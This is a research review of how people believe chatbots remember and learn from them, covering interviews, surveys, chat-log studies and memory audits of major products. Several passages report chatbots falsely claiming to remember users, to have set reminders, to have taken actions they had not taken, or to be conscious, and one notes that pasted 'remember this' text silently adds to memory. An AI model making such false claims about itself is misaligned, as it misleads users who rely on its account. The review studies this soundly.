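Being remembered matters more to people who talk to companion chatbots, which play a friend, partner or fictional character. Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 adults who used such products in February and March 2025, ten of whom mainly used Replika. Many said they began by sharing basic facts and confided more as the chatbot came to seem more human. Its recall of past conversations, emotional tone and constant presence all contributed to this impression. Some shared more than they had meant to.

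One participant, P7, was more careful with ChatGPT than with the companion chatbot. P7 described ChatGPT as "the very intelligent box that I put information into", while the companion seemed to have an identity. Spotify's users had similarly divided between those who saw it as a friend and those who saw it as a machine, but P7 held both views, one for each product.

Several participants were more afraid that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much. P13 liked the companion and dreaded losing their shared history. When asked who owned their conversations, P13 said of the chatbot that "it's her own experiences to keep". Few participants saw the chatbot as an owner, and most saw themselves and the company as in charge.

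Users trusted the companion more than the company behind it. They felt safe from gossip because the chatbot knew nobody in their lives, but many doubted that deleting a chat would remove it from the company's servers. They therefore tried to hide their identity from the company, four by using false names and others by withholding photographs or their full names. Some apps also let users remove particular conversations from the chatbot's memory, and participants used this to shape what it "knew" about them, much as a person chooses what to tell a new friend.

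Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, asked eight people, most of them users of Chinese chatbots and companion apps, about times when a chatbot had remembered or forgotten something. Being remembered could feel like being cared for. One participant said, "It feels like he is a real person." The moments they liked best were often small. One companion asked whether the jasmine from an earlier conversation had dried yet, and another repeated a familiar gesture in a role-play without saying that it remembered.

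Accurate memories could also annoy people. A chatbot asked one woman whether she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke, because she had been feeling low two days earlier. Another user asked for an iced drink on a hot day and got a reminder not to have anything cold. "He does not respect my current choice," the user complained. In a role-play, a character broke off a fight to the death to comfort the user because the chatbot remembered the user's fear of thunder.

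These users expected the chatbot to show a friend's judgment, but it had only shown that it remembered the fact. The same expectation explains why they resented labels. One user was sometimes outgoing, but the chatbot always treated them as introverted. Another said of the chatbot that "he still thinks I am very guarded", however openly they spoke. Someone who regards the chatbot's memory as a file would probably see such a label as an old entry to correct, but someone who regards the chatbot as a person can feel misjudged by a friend.

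P4 in this study had deliberately started a new conversation and did not want an earlier personal problem to come up in it. Like the Chinese students who believed in a buffer, P4 saw a new chat as a fresh start, but the product did not work that way.

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 lonely people in China built their own chatbots and used them for at least a week. Afterward, some wished they could remove past conversations, while others wanted a complete record. Being understood may not depend on lasting memory. Interviewees in *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from AI, trusted a chatbot more when it adapted to their instructions about how to talk, which it can do within a single chat.

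Some users may also pay for a chatbot because they feel it knows them. In *It Knows Me*, a staff member at Tulane University describes giving students free access to a platform with the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT. Many kept paying $20 a month for their own ChatGPT accounts, and one explained, "It just knows me." That reason concerns only what ChatGPT had stored about the student, but the story comes from a single focus group, and the others may have kept paying out of habit or for other features.

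### How common the beliefs are

The interviews can't show how many people hold each belief, and surveys so far have mostly asked about related questions. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyzes the data. Forty-five percent thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and 6% thought a person writes each reply. Only 28% chose the intended answer, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next.

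Frequent use hardly helped, since only 27% of regular users answered correctly and 44% chose the database. Long-time Facebook users had also learned little about the filter. The database theory resembles the "super searcher" that eight of the 19 interviewees described in 2023.

According to the blog post, people who believe that a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. This is plausible, but the poll did not measure it. The database answer is also less wrong than it was, because many chatbots now search the web, and those with memory may search stored facts about the user. More importantly, the question was about how a chatbot answers, not whether it learns from the person asking. When asked how AI learned to write, 39% of respondents knew that it had read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers had written down rules. People who believe the latter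 have little reason to think that their own chats change anything.

The search company DuckDuckGo questioned 1,944 American adults online in June 2026 and published the results that August as *Survey*. Of these adults, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Among AI users, 32% had told a chatbot something they kept from a close friend, relative, colleague, doctor or therapist. Asked about training on their chats, 58% were uncomfortable.

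DuckDuckGo has a commercial reason to publish such figures because it offers its own chat service, Duck.ai, as a private alternative. It balanced its sample by age, gender and region but did not weight the results. Some respondents who read that chatbots train on conversations and were asked whether they knew may have said yes to avoid looking foolish, which would make the 53% too low. The company also writes that people like AI privacy practices less the more they know, but its survey did not compare people before and after they learned something.

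Surveys with better samples show that unease about data is widespread. For the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults. About half used chatbots, and one in ten used them for emotional support. Roughly seven in ten of all adults surveyed expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to become more secure. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, above the contents of their email, and that respondents were reluctant to trade such data for personalized features.

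The students at Tulane made roughly that trade and paid for it as well. People may dislike a trade in general but still accept it from a product they already use. None of these surveys asked whether people think they have a private model or feel that a chatbot is getting to know them.

### The beliefs that recur

Across the interviews, people expressed eight main beliefs about what a chatbot does with their words, and one person often held more than one:

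1. The chatbot forgets everything when a chat ends. People who think so open a new chat to clear it, and repeat what it needs to know.
2. The chatbot never forgets anything. This leads some people to hold back, and could lead others to assume that it already has an important fact.
3. The chatbot picks out points and keeps notes on them. People with this idea worry about what it infers, as well as what they told it.
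4. Everyone's chats train one model. Believers withhold unpublished work and fear that strangers will see their details.
5. The company uses messages only to learn which answers people like. This makes it hard to see how a private detail could ever leak.
6. The user has a private model that improves with use. One believer guarded it from other people's messages, and another typed in personal details undisguised.
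7. The chatbot is getting to know the user as a person would. People then confide more, fear losing the relationship and take an outdated memory as a slight.
8. The company keeps a copy whatever the user deletes. People who expect this protect themselves before they type, with false names or vague details.

Some participants had no theory, and people like them may be the largest group outside the studies. When the 2023 researchers asked P8 to draw how ChatGPT works, she drew something and added, "I mean, I never thought about that before." An interview can create a belief as well as record one, and nobody checked months later whether these beliefs had lasted.

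The interviews also can't show how common any belief is. Two of the 19 people interviewed in 2023 believed in a private model. Even in a random sample of users, that result would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 1% to 33%, and these participants were not randomly sampled. Chiu and Foote heard few new themes after about ten interviews, which suggests that they had covered the range of ideas among people like their participants, but doesn't show how common those ideas are among everyone else.

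Interviews are also weak evidence that a belief causes the behavior that goes with it. A person may withhold personal details because she thinks that chats train the model, but she may equally have been cautious already and adopted that theory to justify her caution. The researchers mostly relied on participants' descriptions of these habits and did not observe them. The people who confide the most may also be missing from the samples. One person who qualified for the 2023 study decided not to take part because an interview might bring out sensitive information.

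## Chat logs: how the belief shows in use and how the chatbot's replies feed it

In interviews, people explain their ideas about a chatbot because a researcher has asked for them. Chat logs show what people typed when they wanted something done, and how the chatbot replied. The replies matter because they can correct a user's misunderstanding of the chatbot or agree with it.

### Users who expect the chatbot to remember

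O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for misunderstandings in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from people who used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models through a free website and agreed to share their chats. The site had no user accounts and carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. It could not search the web, run programs or produce images. The researchers could therefore tell when a user expected something the chatbot couldn't do. That is harder with today's ChatGPT, because what it can do may depend on the user's settings.

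The researchers began with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. One language model flagged any conversation that might show one of eight misconceptions, a second narrowed the list and a third suggested labels. At least one researcher then read each remaining conversation. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 were left. In 450 of these, the user's request assumed an ability that the chatbot lacked. Nearly half of those requests (221) assumed that it could open web pages, and most of the rest treated it as a calculator or asked it to run code or make pictures.

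Eight of the 450, just under 2%, assumed that the chatbot remembered earlier chats. One user asked it to repeat instructions they had once given it and since forgotten. Another opened with code that "you and i were working on earlier". When the chatbot described the pasted script in general terms, this user objected that it had been correcting the code and should know the background. In a third chat, the user asked whether the chatbot remembered their last conversation, learned that it did not, and moved on to a new task.

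The 2% figure is a poor guide to how many people expect a chatbot to remember them. The conversations all involved Python, the site's users were probably more technical than most, and the models may have missed cases. The researchers also defined memory strictly. If someone wrote "remember what you wrote yesterday" and pasted in yesterday's answer, they did not count it, because pasting the text suggests that the user expected the chatbot to need it.

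O'Brien and colleagues had learned to be strict from an earlier attempt with eleven categories, in which coders often disagreed about the same conversation. Agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For instance, coders could not settle whether a user who asks if a program "works" thinks the chatbot can run it. With eight clearer categories and revised rules, agreement rose to 0.72. Even then, the researchers claim only to have found requests that presuppose an ability the chatbot lacks. The user may be testing the chatbot, or may have pasted in a homework assignment without considering which parts it could do. Someone who asks "Do you remember our last convo?" may simply want to know whether it does.

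The logs contain even less evidence of whether people think a chatbot learns from them. Software researchers initially listed the idea that the tool learns from a user's habits and feedback as a possible misconception. The category they kept, "continuous training", covers only requests for up-to-date knowledge, such as the latest version of a code library, and had six cases. Someone who thinks the chatbot is adapting to her has no reason to mention it. If Maya leaves out her penicillin allergy because she thinks the chatbot knows about it, the log won't show that she left it out.

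### How the chatbot replied

Only 138 of the 450 conversations (30.7%) contained a plain refusal such as "I cannot". The researchers counted these by searching for set phrases, so they missed subtler admissions. Refusals were most common when users wanted something the chatbot couldn't easily fake. It refused at some point in 62.9% of the conversations where users wanted an image or other non-text output, compared with 25.3% of those where they wanted it to read a web page, which it could easily describe without opening.

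In other cases the chatbot added a caveat, offered code for the user to run, or attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. Sometimes it acted as though it had an ability it lacked. When one user wanted a reminder to phone someone in two days, it replied that it had set one. When another came back to explain that their laptop had died during a discussion of physics, it offered to continue the conversation, though it had no record of it. But it correctly told the user who wanted the old instructions that it kept nothing between sessions.

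Five users tried to wipe the conversation, usually by typing "clear". The chatbot replied "Understood!" to one and never told any of them that no such command existed. The earlier messages stayed in the context, but these users could have believed they had a fresh start, much like the interviewees who relied on opening a new chat.

O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether people repeated their mistakes, treating each scrambled internet address as one user. Of 144 addresses from which someone had asked the chatbot to read a web page, 26 (18%) had done so in more than one conversation. Image requests came from 62 addresses, with no repeats from any of them. Perhaps users realize their mistake when no picture appears but not when the chatbot invents a summary. But the researchers point out that people who saw a clear failure may have stopped using the site, while people who got a convincing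 fake had more reason to return. The eight cases involving memory are too few for the same comparison. Still, the chatbot can claim to remember something as easily as it can summarize a page it hasn't read, and the user may have no quick way to check the claim.

### "Of course I remember"

The chats collected for *Generative Confidants* include a case of this kind that is harder to judge. The researchers asked 24 people who often used AI for emotional support to keep diaries for two weeks, and 22 of them also supplied a total of 75 transcripts. In one, a participant whom the researchers call Syrl wanted advice on how to stop attracting the same kind of people. Syrl added, "i dunno if you remember", and mentioned bringing up self-fulfilling prophecies in an earlier conversation. The chatbot answered, "LOL, of course I remember!" and said that such prophecies keep people stuck in loops.

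The published study does not establish whether the chatbot had access to the earlier conversation, because it gives neither the product nor the memory setting for this chat. The UK Data Service holds the transcripts and diaries from *Generative Confidants*, and the diary form included a question about which chatbot the person had used. The answer could narrow the possibilities, but settling the matter would still require knowing what the product had stored about Syrl at the time.

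The reply offers no evidence of memory. Syrl's message had already supplied the topic, and the remark about loops is general knowledge. A chatbot that remembered could have named something Syrl had left out, such as the person the earlier chat was about. The researchers quote the exchange to show how a chatbot copies its user's style, since Syrl had just written "lol" in brackets and the reply put "LOL" in brackets too. The copying may add to the feeling of talking to someone familiar, though the chatbot needs only the current message to do it.

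In another transcript, the chatbot implied that it had learned from other people. Owen had cut off contact with an abusive relative and was afraid that the relative would come looking. To reassure Owen, the chatbot said it had seen many people in this situation and that none of their abusers had found them. Its training data may have included such stories, but it has not followed anyone's case, and nothing in the exchange supports the claim. Owen could have relied on that claim when deciding whether to take precautions.

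### Why a chatbot can be wrong about itself

A chatbot may not know whether it has a memory, because a model's training cannot settle which features a particular product will have. O'Brien and colleagues note that a company could have connected the models behind WildChat to web search and other tools, but this site didn't. Without an accurate description of the product in its context, the model has to guess.

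A chatbot can therefore wrongly claim or wrongly deny that it remembers earlier sessions. The statement that it kept nothing between sessions was true on the WildChat site but would be false in ChatGPT with memory switched on. Lin's distinction between a trained model and the system built around it explains how this can happen without any change in the model.

Researchers do not seem to have published a systematic test of how accurately current chatbots describe their own memory and training. The nearest evidence concerns how chatbots describe their actions and other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the research group Transluce on a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model, which frequently claimed to have taken actions it had not taken and defended these claims when users objected. They also cite an analysis of logs from Google's Bard, whose replies sometimes described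 abilities it lacked. Both systems are now old, and newer ones may do better. A fairly simple direct test would put the same questions to a chatbot with memory on and off and compare its answers with what the product has stored.

*YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (Roine, Refsum and Rettberg, 2026) examines the published transcript of a February 2023 conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave the journalist Kevin Roose a detailed false account of its own training. Roose asked who had trained it, and it named Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names of textbook examples. He asked for their surnames, and it supplied them along with an anecdote about each person. When he asked whether the names were real, it said they weren't and that its trainers were hiding their identities from it.

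### How the assumption could harden

Each of Roose's questions took something for granted, and the next reply built on it. This can happen in any chat because each reply becomes part of the context for the next one, and chatbots' tendency to agree with their users makes it more likely. Suppose Maya writes, "You know my allergies, so which antibiotic should I ask about?" If the chatbot replies that it will keep her allergies in mind, the conversation now contains two statements that it knows them. Later replies are likely to stay consistent with both, which looks to Maya like confirmation. Next time she may see even less reason to mention her penicillin allergy.

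In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) describe a similar process in mental health, which they call bidirectional belief amplification. A user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, which in turn strengthen the belief. They tested this by simulating 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

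The simulation is better evidence about chatbots than about people, because no human took part. It also concerned paranoia, so it is only an analogy for beliefs about memory. WildChat contains conversations with real users, but most end without showing whether the user's belief changed. Some users caught the chatbot in a false claim. One spent several turns asking how it had picked "random" numbers for a game, until it admitted that they were only hypothetical examples. Others were correctly told that the chatbot couldn't do a task and replied that it could. Chatbots' tendency to play along with users' beliefs is well documented. It is plausible that this strengthens those beliefs, but these logs don't show it.

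### Users who thought they had awakened a chatbot

The belief has gone much further in a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot, or whose families did. Many came through a support group, and news organizations had covered some of the cases. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion.

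One of these users wanted to preserve a chatbot's personality despite the product's safeguards. The user asked the chatbot to write a ritual message, then pasted it into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot responded that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and that the user had built "a symbolic consciousness scaffolding". A simpler explanation is that the same character appeared each time because the same text was in the context of each new conversation. The user was doing by hand roughly what a product's memory does automatically, and the model's weights did not change. But the user could easily see the returning character as a being they had brought to life.

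Across the logs, the chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. A language model applied these labels, and on a sample of 560 messages it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with one another. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The claims may have kept people talking, or the safeguards may have weakened as the chats went on, but the logs don't show which.

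None of these percentages applies to ordinary use. The researchers chose the 19 cases because something had gone wrong, and one person can contribute thousands of messages. The study shows what such conversations look like, but not how often they occur or whether the chatbot caused the delusions.

How a chatbot describes itself also depends on the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, one rater noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me". Raters noted that the later GPT-5 avoided such claims and seemed to understand that it was a machine, although one thought it still entertained the user's ideas. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the difference suggests developers can reduce such false claims.

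### What logs and interviews each miss

Logs preserve details that people are unlikely to recall in an interview, such as the exact words a chatbot used when it claimed to remember the user, or how much of the conversation it wrote. In *Generative Confidants*, the chatbot's messages averaged 266 words and the participants' averaged 38. Logs can also show whether someone makes the same mistake again weeks later.

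Chat logs have gaps too. The WildChat users knew that their conversations would become public, and the participants in *Generative Confidants* chose which chats to hand over, so the most private conversations are probably missing. A log also can't show why a person typed something or what she decided not to type. An interviewer can ask about both, for example why Maya didn't mention her allergy.

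Syrl's case shows how much chat logs and interviews can differ as evidence of what a user believes. From the transcript alone, Syrl might seem to believe that the chatbot remembers their life. In the interview, Syrl described taking everything it wrote "with a grain of salt" and knowing that it did not really understand, yet also thought of it as something like a best friend. The researchers do not report whether Syrl believed that reply.

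## Company documents and audits: what chatbots keep about a user

A transcript can show that a chatbot claimed to remember something, but not what the product had stored. To learn what is stored, researchers can read the companies' help pages and announcements or audit the products. In an audit, they either read data that users donate or open test accounts and enter details about invented people. They sometimes find that memory works differently from how the company describes it.

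### Three versions of ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT has had three versions of memory, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of the latest one. In the version launched in April 2024, the model saved a short note during a chat when something in a message seemed worth keeping, for instance that the user likes short answers. It did this with a tool called "bio", which adds, changes or deletes notes about the user, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* explains. The product could then add the notes to the context of later chats. OpenAI now compares this system to a person who jots down a few things and forgets the rest, and admits that the notes often went out of date.

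In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that it calls dreaming. It goes through the user's past chats and gathers information that may be useful later, so the user doesn't have to say "remember this". For about a year, dreaming supplemented the saved notes. OpenAI says that in this form it "was never sufficient as a standalone memory system".

The June 2026 version relies much more on dreaming, which continually rewrites a synthesized memory as the user's circumstances change. Paying users in the United States got this version first. OpenAI planned to extend it to free users after cutting the computing power needed to serve them to about a fifth. Some users can still switch back to the old list, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT doesn't search a user's whole history for every reply, but there is no separate limit on how much of it ChatGPT can draw on. Remembered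 details can also affect its web searches, for example by adding the user's diet to a search for restaurants.

OpenAI says dreaming allows ChatGPT to "learn from many conversations", but describes the result as context for later chats. Someone who already believes she has a private model could easily read the announcement as confirmation.

OpenAI also reports that, in its own tests, the new version is better at recalling facts, following preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. The tests measure whether ChatGPT correctly uses what it knows about a user, not whether the user wanted ChatGPT to know it.

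### A trip to Singapore

OpenAI illustrates the new memory with a trip to Singapore. Suppose that in May, Maya asks ChatGPT to help with a presentation and mentions, "I'm going to Singapore in July." Her sentence stays in the context for the rest of that chat. The 2024 system might have saved it as a note, and very probably would have if she had added "remember". Under the current system, the background process can pick it up from the chat later, and her memory might then include the line "You're going to Singapore in July".

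OpenAI published two ChatGPT replies to a user who asked for help planning a few free days at the end of a July work trip to Singapore. The reply without memory is a standard tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the beaches. The reply with memory suggests a bird park and a night safari because the user likes wildlife photography, and favors restaurants that take reservations because the user dislikes cramped solo seating. It also calls the user's need for air conditioning "unusually strict". The request mentioned none of these preferences. Some users would be delighted by the second reply, while others would wonder what else ChatGPT had stored about them.

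If ChatGPT's memory still lists Maya as being in Singapore in August, after her trip has ended, it may suggest the wrong restaurants when she asks for takeout tonight. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT gives the time in Singapore as 5:19 on Sunday morning and lists 24-hour restaurants there. With the new system, the memory entry changes to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and ChatGPT recommends places near the user's home.

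A trip is an easy case because the sentence includes a date, but other facts stop being true without any sign. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) describes a question about physical discomfort that became a lasting note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". People rarely tell a chatbot that a cough has gone, so a process that rewrites memory from their chats may have no evidence that the note is out of date.

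Now suppose Maya wants ChatGPT to forget the trip. She has several options, and most of them remove only part of the information:

- If she selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT should bring the trip up less often, but the information stays where it was.
- If she deletes the chat, any saved note that came from it remains.
- If she deletes the saved note, the chat remains, and ChatGPT may still draw on it.
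- If she turns memory off, her chats remain, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them if she turns it on again.
- If she disconnects her email, ChatGPT loses access to the flight confirmation, but not to earlier chats that used it.

To remove the trip completely, she has to delete it from the memory summary, the saved notes, the chats and any uploaded files, and disconnect any linked account that mentions it. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted notes for up to 30 days. If she has left "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may already have used her chats and remembered information for training. Deleting a chat doesn't change a model already trained on it, and reliably removing information from a trained model is still an unsolved problem, as Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) note in *FORGETMENOT*.

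She could have avoided most of this by mentioning the trip in a temporary chat, which creates no memories. Before starting the chat, she can also choose whether it uses the memories ChatGPT already has. But if she later saves the chat, ChatGPT may use it like any other.

### Different defaults in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic extended persistent memory to all users of its chatbot Claude in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. Memory is on by default for free and individual paying users, as Anthropic explains in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. At organizations, administrators decide whether memory is available, and each user must then turn it on.

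Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about what memory may contain. Claude saves sensitive topics such as health, politics and gender identity only if the user allows it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default*. It doesn't save government identification numbers, criminal history or immigration status, and it tells the user so. The same memory now serves ordinary chats and Cowork, another Anthropic product. Someone who thinks of these as two separate assistants may be surprised when one uses what she told the other.

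Claude can also search a user's past chats, and this too is on by default. According to an Anthropic help page, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation. Claude's incognito chats are roughly equivalent to ChatGPT's temporary chats.

Under these defaults, ChatGPT may well have saved Maya's allergy. Claude's memory would normally leave it out because it is a health detail, although Claude might find it by searching her old chats. The belief that "it already knows about my allergy" could therefore be right in one product and wrong in another, and Maya would not notice the difference until she asked for an antibiotic.

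Google's Gemini also has memory on by default, according to Jarin and colleagues, and can draw on sources outside the chat. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) point out in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* that it can use a person's Google search history, so it may know things the user never told any chatbot. Google's instructions described a way to delete all memories at once, but the option was missing from Jarin and colleagues' test accounts, so they deleted the accounts' recorded activity instead.

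### What the saved notes contain

Researchers can see what a chatbot has kept about real people most directly by asking those people for their data. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, used their legal right to obtain a copy of their data and donated it. The study's 2,050 memories came from 65 of them. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* analyzed a more international collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users. Garimella used a language model to label the memories and calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors.

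Garimella found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6% of the memories, compared with 4% in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Zaman and Hoque put the share at 4.6% of 7,051 memory entries. Their entries and Garimella's both came from 766 users, out of about the same number of donors, so the two analyses probably describe the same people and do not confirm each other independently.

All three figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that saved notes "relied on strong cues", such as an instruction to remember. The model must have responded to much weaker cues most of the time.

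Garimella estimates that about 65% of the memories the chatbot kept contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. About 15% included a name, and 5.8% identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. These people had no way of knowing about the notes. Garimella classed 84 memories (0.7%) as highly sensitive. The collection also included a student's database password and a list of one user's psychiatric drugs with their doses.

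*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found personal data in 28% of memories, using the broad definition in European law, which counts even a name. It found health information in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked. About half of the memories described the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal, and one recorded a fear of failure in major career decisions. The interviewees who minded inferences more than storage therefore had good reason for their concern.

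The notes are mostly accurate, but the study's headline figure is weaker evidence of this than it appears. On average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. But long histories contain most common words, and a false note can easily consist of words the user has typed. When the researchers compared each memory only with the message that had prompted it, the overlap was 47%. In a better test, they had a language model judge whether each memory followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the last group may have been correct, because the model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

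The inferences can turn a request into a trait. A user who typed "Give me bands like Nirvana" got the note "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, but someone choosing music for a friend's party could have typed the same thing. Errors can also be much worse. In Wang, Beeghly and colleagues' *Personalization Double Binds*, one participant said that nothing in ChatGPT's saved memories was true, including the name and age.

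Zaman and Hoque used a language model to look for personal health information in 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found such information in 21% of the conversations and 41% of the memory entries. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory increases the risk to privacy by turning passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses.

The examples support this claim better than the totals do. The language model gave 82% of memory entries its lowest risk score, so more than half of the entries it classified as health information carried no privacy risk on its own scale. Most of the health entries (62%) fell into a category for details such as age, gender and occupation. Symptoms made up 16% of the health disclosures in conversations but only 4% of those in memory. The proportion of high-risk entries was about the same in conversations and memory, at 3.6%.

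Memory can pose a greater danger than chats. Garimella points out that a person's chat history is long and messy, while the memory file is a short summary of what seemed most worth knowing. A stranger could therefore learn about the user faster from the file. Its contents can also turn up in unrelated conversations.

All three analyses are limited to saved notes. Zaman and Hoque's donors handed over their data in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced the current system. A memory that draws on whole conversations could contain more than these notes did and might be more accurate.

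### When a suggestion becomes a fact

A chatbot can also store its own ideas as facts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* includes an example in which a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation, probably a fictional character's, to "something more interesting". ChatGPT then saved a note that this person was now a creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message didn't mention fashion, so the idea presumably came from ChatGPT.

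In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle this problem. Agents are AI systems that can act for a user, for instance by sending messages. In one example, an agent offers to decline all future sales pitches, and the user either accepts or moves on without answering. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, an agent that remembers properly should decline it in the first case and ask the user in the second.

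The researchers wrote 160 such scenarios and placed them in invented histories of 18 sessions each. They tested two existing personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, each with two language models. The agents got both cases right in only 6% to 21% of the pairs. When an agent kept a proposal that the user had ignored, it stored the proposal as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and the model.

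Turning memory on also made the agents more likely to act on an ignored proposal, by 4 to 14 percentage points. In a separate test without these agents, one model that could reason before answering got 7% of the pairs right when it saw only the proposals, and 73% when it also saw whether the user had accepted them. Much of the problem therefore comes from notes that omit who suggested something and whether anyone agreed.

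The tests used scripted histories and small models, so they don't show how often ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini makes the same mistake. But the situation is common. In WildChat, a collection of public conversations, Chen and colleagues found that users did not respond to 24% of the chatbot's proposals. If Maya ignores a chatbot's suggestion to avoid gluten and the product treats it as agreed, she may start getting gluten-free recipes. She would probably assume that something she said had caused this.

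### What users can see and delete

Jarin and colleagues tested whether users can find out what a chatbot has kept. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, from diet and job to bankruptcy and drug use. They made the details unusual so that a correct answer would most likely come from memory. In June and July 2026 they worked these details into chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika, without asking the chatbots to remember them. They then deleted the chat history, left the memory in place and checked what remained.

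ChatGPT had kept 67 of the 83 details, and its memory page showed 33 of them. When the researchers asked ChatGPT what it remembered about them, its answers included 26 of the details. Asking about each detail separately brought out 59. A user who checks the page or asks a general question could miss half or more of what ChatGPT has kept. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the details on a memory page, but direct questions brought out 30% from Gemini and 35% from Copilot. Claude kept the least, at 31%, and direct questions revealed no more of the details than its memory page did.

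OpenAI warns that its summary is incomplete, so this kind of gap is partly by design. But users may not read the warning, and they can only ask ChatGPT to delete what they know about.

The researchers also pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this", which a forwarded email might include. Copilot then kept 65% of the details instead of 40%. Claude kept 47% instead of 31%, including phone numbers and legal names, which it had not saved before. An email from someone else can therefore add to what a chatbot remembers about a user without the user noticing.

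Finally, the researchers deleted the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again about each detail. ChatGPT still answered correctly 27% of the time, Copilot 24%, Replika 13%, Claude under 1% and Gemini never, although less direct prompts did get a few details out of Gemini. The results suggest that deletion doesn't always work at once, but they don't show that the companies keep the information permanently, because OpenAI says that deletion takes time to spread through its systems. Some correct answers could also have been lucky guesses, since details like relationship status have few possible values. Repeating the test after 30 days would be much more informative.

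Asking the chatbot what it keeps is no substitute for a reliable list. Copilot said it didn't have a birth date, then gave it when prompted differently. In *Personalization Double Binds*, participants used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT whether it knew their name. It said no in 39% of cases where the user had entered a name in the settings. Among users who hadn't entered one, it gave a name 24% of the time, and 15 of those 36 names were wrong. This comes close to the missing test of whether chatbots describe their own memory correctly, but it covers only one fact and a model from spring 2025.

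In the same study, 68% of ChatGPT users did not know that the list existed, including 55% of those whose list had something in it. After looking at it, 91% said they would keep using memory. By the end of the study, after seeing their chatbot answer a series of standard questions, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on. Wang and colleagues conclude that seeing personalization in action affects people more than reading about it. However, the participants had answered 13 questions, including some about loans and housing, and they might have reacted differently after a week of ordinary use.

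### How much a user's account changes the reply

To find out how much personalization changes chatbots' answers, Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in April and May 2025. Each participant pasted the same 13 questions into their own account and sent back the answers. The researchers also asked the same models these questions directly, with no account or history.

*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* reports that answers varied much more across real users' accounts than when the models ran without an account. When a question called for five companies, the models without an account named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% for real users. Answers to factual questions also differed. On one multiple-choice question about medicine, real accounts produced all four possible answers, including some that the model without an account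 never gave. The study deliberately used questions that the models did not always answer the same way, so these results do not give a typical error rate.

Memory isn't the only possible cause, because a chatbot product also gives the model instructions that a bare model doesn't receive, and these may change its answers for all users. The study shows that people get different answers in their own accounts, but not how much of the difference comes from information the product has stored about them.

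Researchers often avoid the cost of recruiting real users by simulating them, for example by adding "Keep in mind that I am Black" to a question. In *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang and colleagues show that this can be misleading. When questions included such a sentence, the model behind ChatGPT recommended the film *Black Panther* to every simulated Black user and 6% of simulated white users. Among the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, the film came up once. The model also recommended *Little Women* to all simulated women and no simulated men.

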